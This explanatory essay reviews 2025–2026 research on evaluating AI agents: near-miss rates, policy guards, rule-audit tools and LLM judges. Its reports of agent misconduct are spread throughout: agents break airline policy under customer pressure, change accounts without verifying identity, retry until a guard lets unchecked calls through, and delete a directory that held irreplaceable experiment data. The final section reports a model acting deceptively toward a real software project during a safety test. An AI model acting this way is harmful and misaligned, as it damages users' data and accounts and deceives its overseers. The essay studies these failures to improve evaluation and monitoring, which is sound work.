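Simulated customers may therefore make agents look safer than they are. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined 13 airline tasks in which the customer pressed the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar overall scores. Rabinovich and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a model broke the policy and how often it had a near-miss, so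 counting violations doesn't reveal the hidden risk either.

### Counting calls instead of runs

A guard is software that inspects an agent's action before it takes effect. In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) built one from a second language model. This guard reads the whole conversation, then either allows a proposed change or blocks it and tells the agent which step is missing. They compared it with ToolGuard, which uses programs as its guard and gives fixed error messages.

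Kang and colleagues counted near-misses per call, whereas Rabinovich and colleagues counted them per run. If an agent makes four changes and skips a required lookup for one of them, Kang and colleagues count one bad call out of four, and Rabinovich and colleagues count one near-miss run. The table gives the share of completed changes that lacked a required lookup, in tasks where the agent was supposed to change something.

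| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 33.8% | 38.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.7% | 35.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.5% | 22.2% | 15.9% |

ToolGuard enforces the policy, yet the near-miss rate rose for all three agents. Kang and colleagues think that blocked agents tried again with different details until a call went through, still without doing the lookup. Another possible reason is that ToolGuard does its own lookups, between seven and ten per run, which don't appear in the agent's log. Some calls counted as near-misses may therefore have been safe because ToolGuard had checked them. The agent still made a poor decision in those cases, but the rate may overstate how much the outcome depended on luck.

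ToolGuard also made agents less useful. It blocked 79% of the changes Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted. On tasks that required a change, the share this agent completed in all four attempts fell from 50% to 19%. With PolicyGuard, which blocked 37%, the share rose to 58%. Both guards prevented forbidden changes in every attempt by this agent, so a developer who looked only at those changes would miss this difference.

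The same researchers later built *PolicyGuide*, which tracks an agent's place in the whole procedure and tells it what to do next. They counted calls only in runs that passed. On the airline tasks, GPT 5.4 skipped a required lookup for 25.4% of changes with no guard, 32.5% with PolicyGuard and 15.6% with PolicyGuide. PolicyGuard had lowered this rate when all runs were counted, but raised it among runs that passed. The researchers don't explain the reversal. PolicyGuard may have helped some runs pass that would otherwise have failed, and those runs may have contained more skipped lookups. The two studies may also have required different lookups.

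In the telecom tasks, the near-miss rate by the lookup measure was zero with or without a guard. But that measure can't detect whether the agent asked for consent or diagnosed a fault before trying to fix it, so two of the researchers wrote a fuller set of rules covering these steps and their order. Agents followed the full procedure in only 28 of 79 successful runs without a guard, compared with 90 of 142 with PolicyGuide.

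### Broken rules that don't matter much

In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) describe AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check the agent's log against them. AgentPex found at least one broken rule in 48 (83%) of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs that got a perfect score from the benchmark.

Of the 723 violations across all of this model's runs, 449 broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. That rule may matter to the software, but breaking it puts nobody's booking at risk. In more serious violations, the model failed 30 times to confirm that a change had worked, and 11 times it did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator. Another model, o4-mini, changed accounts seven times without verifying the customer's identity. If a developer subtracted a point for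 every broken rule, training would mostly teach Claude to format its messages correctly. Each rule's weight should reflect how much harm breaking it could cause.

Result-based scoring can also fail agents that acted well. Kirgis and colleagues examined an older version of the airline benchmark and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. In some, the official answer contradicted the policy the agent had been told to follow. Without the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks an agent completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. An agent trained on the original scores would sometimes have lost reward for obeying its instructions.

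### Mistakes judged without hindsight

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring decision quality. It covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, general computer use and science. A step counted as a mistake only if the agent had committed to a decision, the decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time (the instructions explicitly ruled out hindsight), and it led away from any path that could still solve the task.

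People can apply this standard fairly consistently. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run. Cohen's kappa was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for where the first one occurred, well above the 0.36 to 0.45 for process ratings of web agents. However, this agreement doesn't prove that the annotators ignored the outcomes of the runs.

Agents solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The figure was 72% in software engineering but only 19% in computer use. A software agent that breaks something often gets an error message from a failed test, which helps it fix the problem, so luck probably isn't the main reason for the difference. Many of the successes in software engineering are recoveries made partly with the help of tests.

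The definition also leaves out the typical action that was risky but turned out well. An unchecked deletion that frees the disk doesn't lead away from a solution, so it doesn't count as a mistake, however reckless it was. Rahman and colleagues covered such cases in a separate safety audit, in which language models looked for unsafe actions. The models flagged 65, none of which the task required. In 97% of cases the agent hadn't acknowledged any risk, and 75% of the actions were irreversible.

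One case closely resembles the full disk example. An agent building a project ran out of disk space, so it cleared the largest directory it could find. The project then built, and the benchmark marked the task as solved. But the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and weeks of computation were lost. The harm happened and the benchmark's score did not reflect it, so this was not a near-miss. A test for missing files would have detected the loss, but the agent would have passed the same test if the directory had been worthless.

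Even if each of the 65 actions came from a different run, they would affect only 2.6% of runs. The true number is uncertain because the two language models' assessments differed more on safety than on anything else. A simple keyword search would have missed 77% of the flagged actions. Developers who want to find such rare events have to read whole logs or use a model to read them.

### How much a result still tells

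Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that an agent that succeeded through a shortcut may fail if the setting changes slightly. They are answering the objection that "a win is a win", meaning that success by an unexpected route still shows ability. Their answer is convincing for lucky runs, but it doesn't follow that results are uninformative.

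Research on robots shows that they can be quite informative. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, tested seven robot-control models on simulated household tasks. They wrote safety rules about the order of events, for instance that a robot must keep a stable grip on an object until it releases it. They then divided the number of violations by the number of opportunities to break a rule:

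risk per opportunity = violations / events that brought a rule into play

This prevents a robot from looking safe merely because it attempted little. By this measure, failed runs were between 1.7 and 7 times as risky as successful ones, depending on the model. Sharma and colleagues found a weaker pattern in customer service. Failed runs averaged 56.9 out of 100 for following the rules on communicating with customers, while successful runs averaged 70.2.

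A task's result is therefore a reasonable guide to which logs to review more closely. But part of the link between failing and breaking safety rules in the robot tasks probably exists because losing its grip breaks a safety rule and also makes a robot likely to fail. Skipping a check before a deletion does not directly make an agent likely to fail its task.

The robot results also include an exception in tasks that involved plating and serving food, where successful runs had about 0.10 violations per opportunity, compared with 0.06 for all runs. Some robots seem to have finished the job through unsafe contact, and a developer who inspected only failures would miss these runs.

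Success rates are also a risky way to compare the safety of whole models. On the simpler of two sets of tasks, models that succeeded more often were also safer. On the more complex set, models that succeeded more often seemed less safe, although with only five models the relationship was not statistically significant. Failure can be a warning sign about an individual run even when a high success rate is little evidence that a model is safe.

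### Language models as judges

Nobody can read every log, so developers increasingly use *LLM judges*, language models that score runs in place of human raters. Rahman and colleagues tested six judges on logs that people had already labeled. The table shows the results for software engineering, where 306 of the 600 runs contained a mistake.

| LLM judge | Found the exact first mistake | Runs with a mistake that it flagged | Flagged runs that really had a mistake |
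|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 70.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 82.0% | 60.9% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 73.6% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 66.2% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 62.1% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 31.7% | 66.0% |

The figures in the last column are only slightly better than the 51% that a judge would get right by flagging every run. GPT-5.5 caught most of the bad runs but raised many false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed more than two thirds of the bad runs. Training an agent on GPT-5.5's verdicts could therefore penalize sound decisions, and training it on Claude Opus 4.6's could reward many poor ones.

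Training can improve a judge. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on the human labels, and it located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models did. Their reward multiplies *R*₁, the share of correct steps that the judge accepts, by *R*₂, the share of mistakes that it catches. A judge that accepts every step has *R*₁ = 1 and *R*₂ = 0, so it scores 0. If the reward were the average of the two, that judge would score 0.5, and a model could easily learn to approve everything.

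When Scout chose the best of several attempts at each task, the success rate on one benchmark was 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by the strongest agents. This shows that Scout can recognize runs that will pass, but not that it would reject a run with a lucky deletion, since the benchmark would pass that run too.

LLM judges may also favor inaction more than people do. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave moral dilemmas to language models and to samples of Americans, and the models showed a stronger omission bias. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question. The researchers compared models with and without fine-tuning and traced both biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

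These models were giving advice on dilemmas, so the size of the bias may be different when models score logs. A developer could easily test a judge for the tendency to say "no" by asking whether the agent should have stopped the faulty deletion and, separately, whether it should have let the deletion run. A judge that answers "no" to both is responding to the wording.

### Telling a judge what to score

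Instructions can direct a judge to assess what the agent did. Kang and colleagues tell PolicyGuard to trust only facts that a tool has confirmed, not the customer's claims. The stricter version of the instructions counts a required action as missing if the agent never performed it. Under this rule, it would not help the agent if an honest customer guessed the booking time correctly.

The timing of the judgment may matter more than the wording. PolicyGuard gives its verdict before there is a result. Developers could do the same with finished runs by cutting off the log just before each irreversible command and asking the judge whether the agent should go ahead.

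A judge still needs to see everything that came before. When the researchers removed the conversation and left only the record of tool calls, the judge allowed no changes in 104 runs where a change was required. It could no longer tell whether the customer had agreed to anything. Yet the agents it supervised succeeded in 99% of runs where the right response was to refuse. A test that included only those runs would make this judge look excellent, even though it prevented the agents from making any changes.

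Separating the judge from the agent also helps. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own proposed changes using the same policy and checklist, the share of airline tasks it completed in all four attempts rose from 46% to 50%. With a separate copy of the model as the judge, the share rose to 58%. This comparison involved only one model, so it doesn't show that self-review is always weaker.

None of these audits gave an LLM judge the same decision once with a good ending and once with a bad one, so they can't show whether such judges have outcome bias. This test would be easier to run than the experiments on people, because a developer can show each version to a fresh copy of the judge, so neither rating can affect the other. The logs should include the odds and everything the agent knew. The developer could then repeat the test with an instruction to ignore the ending, and again with the ending removed.

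Reviewers can condemn an action that did no damage, as an incident in July 2026 shows. During a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model made by Anthropic acted deceptively and harmfully towards a real software project outside the test. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reports that no harm resulted, but it still treated the model's behavior as a failure and replayed the scenario to study what affected it. Anthropic's assessment called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The reviewers were specialists investigating a single serious incident, with far more time and reason to look past the harmless result than a rater working through hundreds of ordinary logs.
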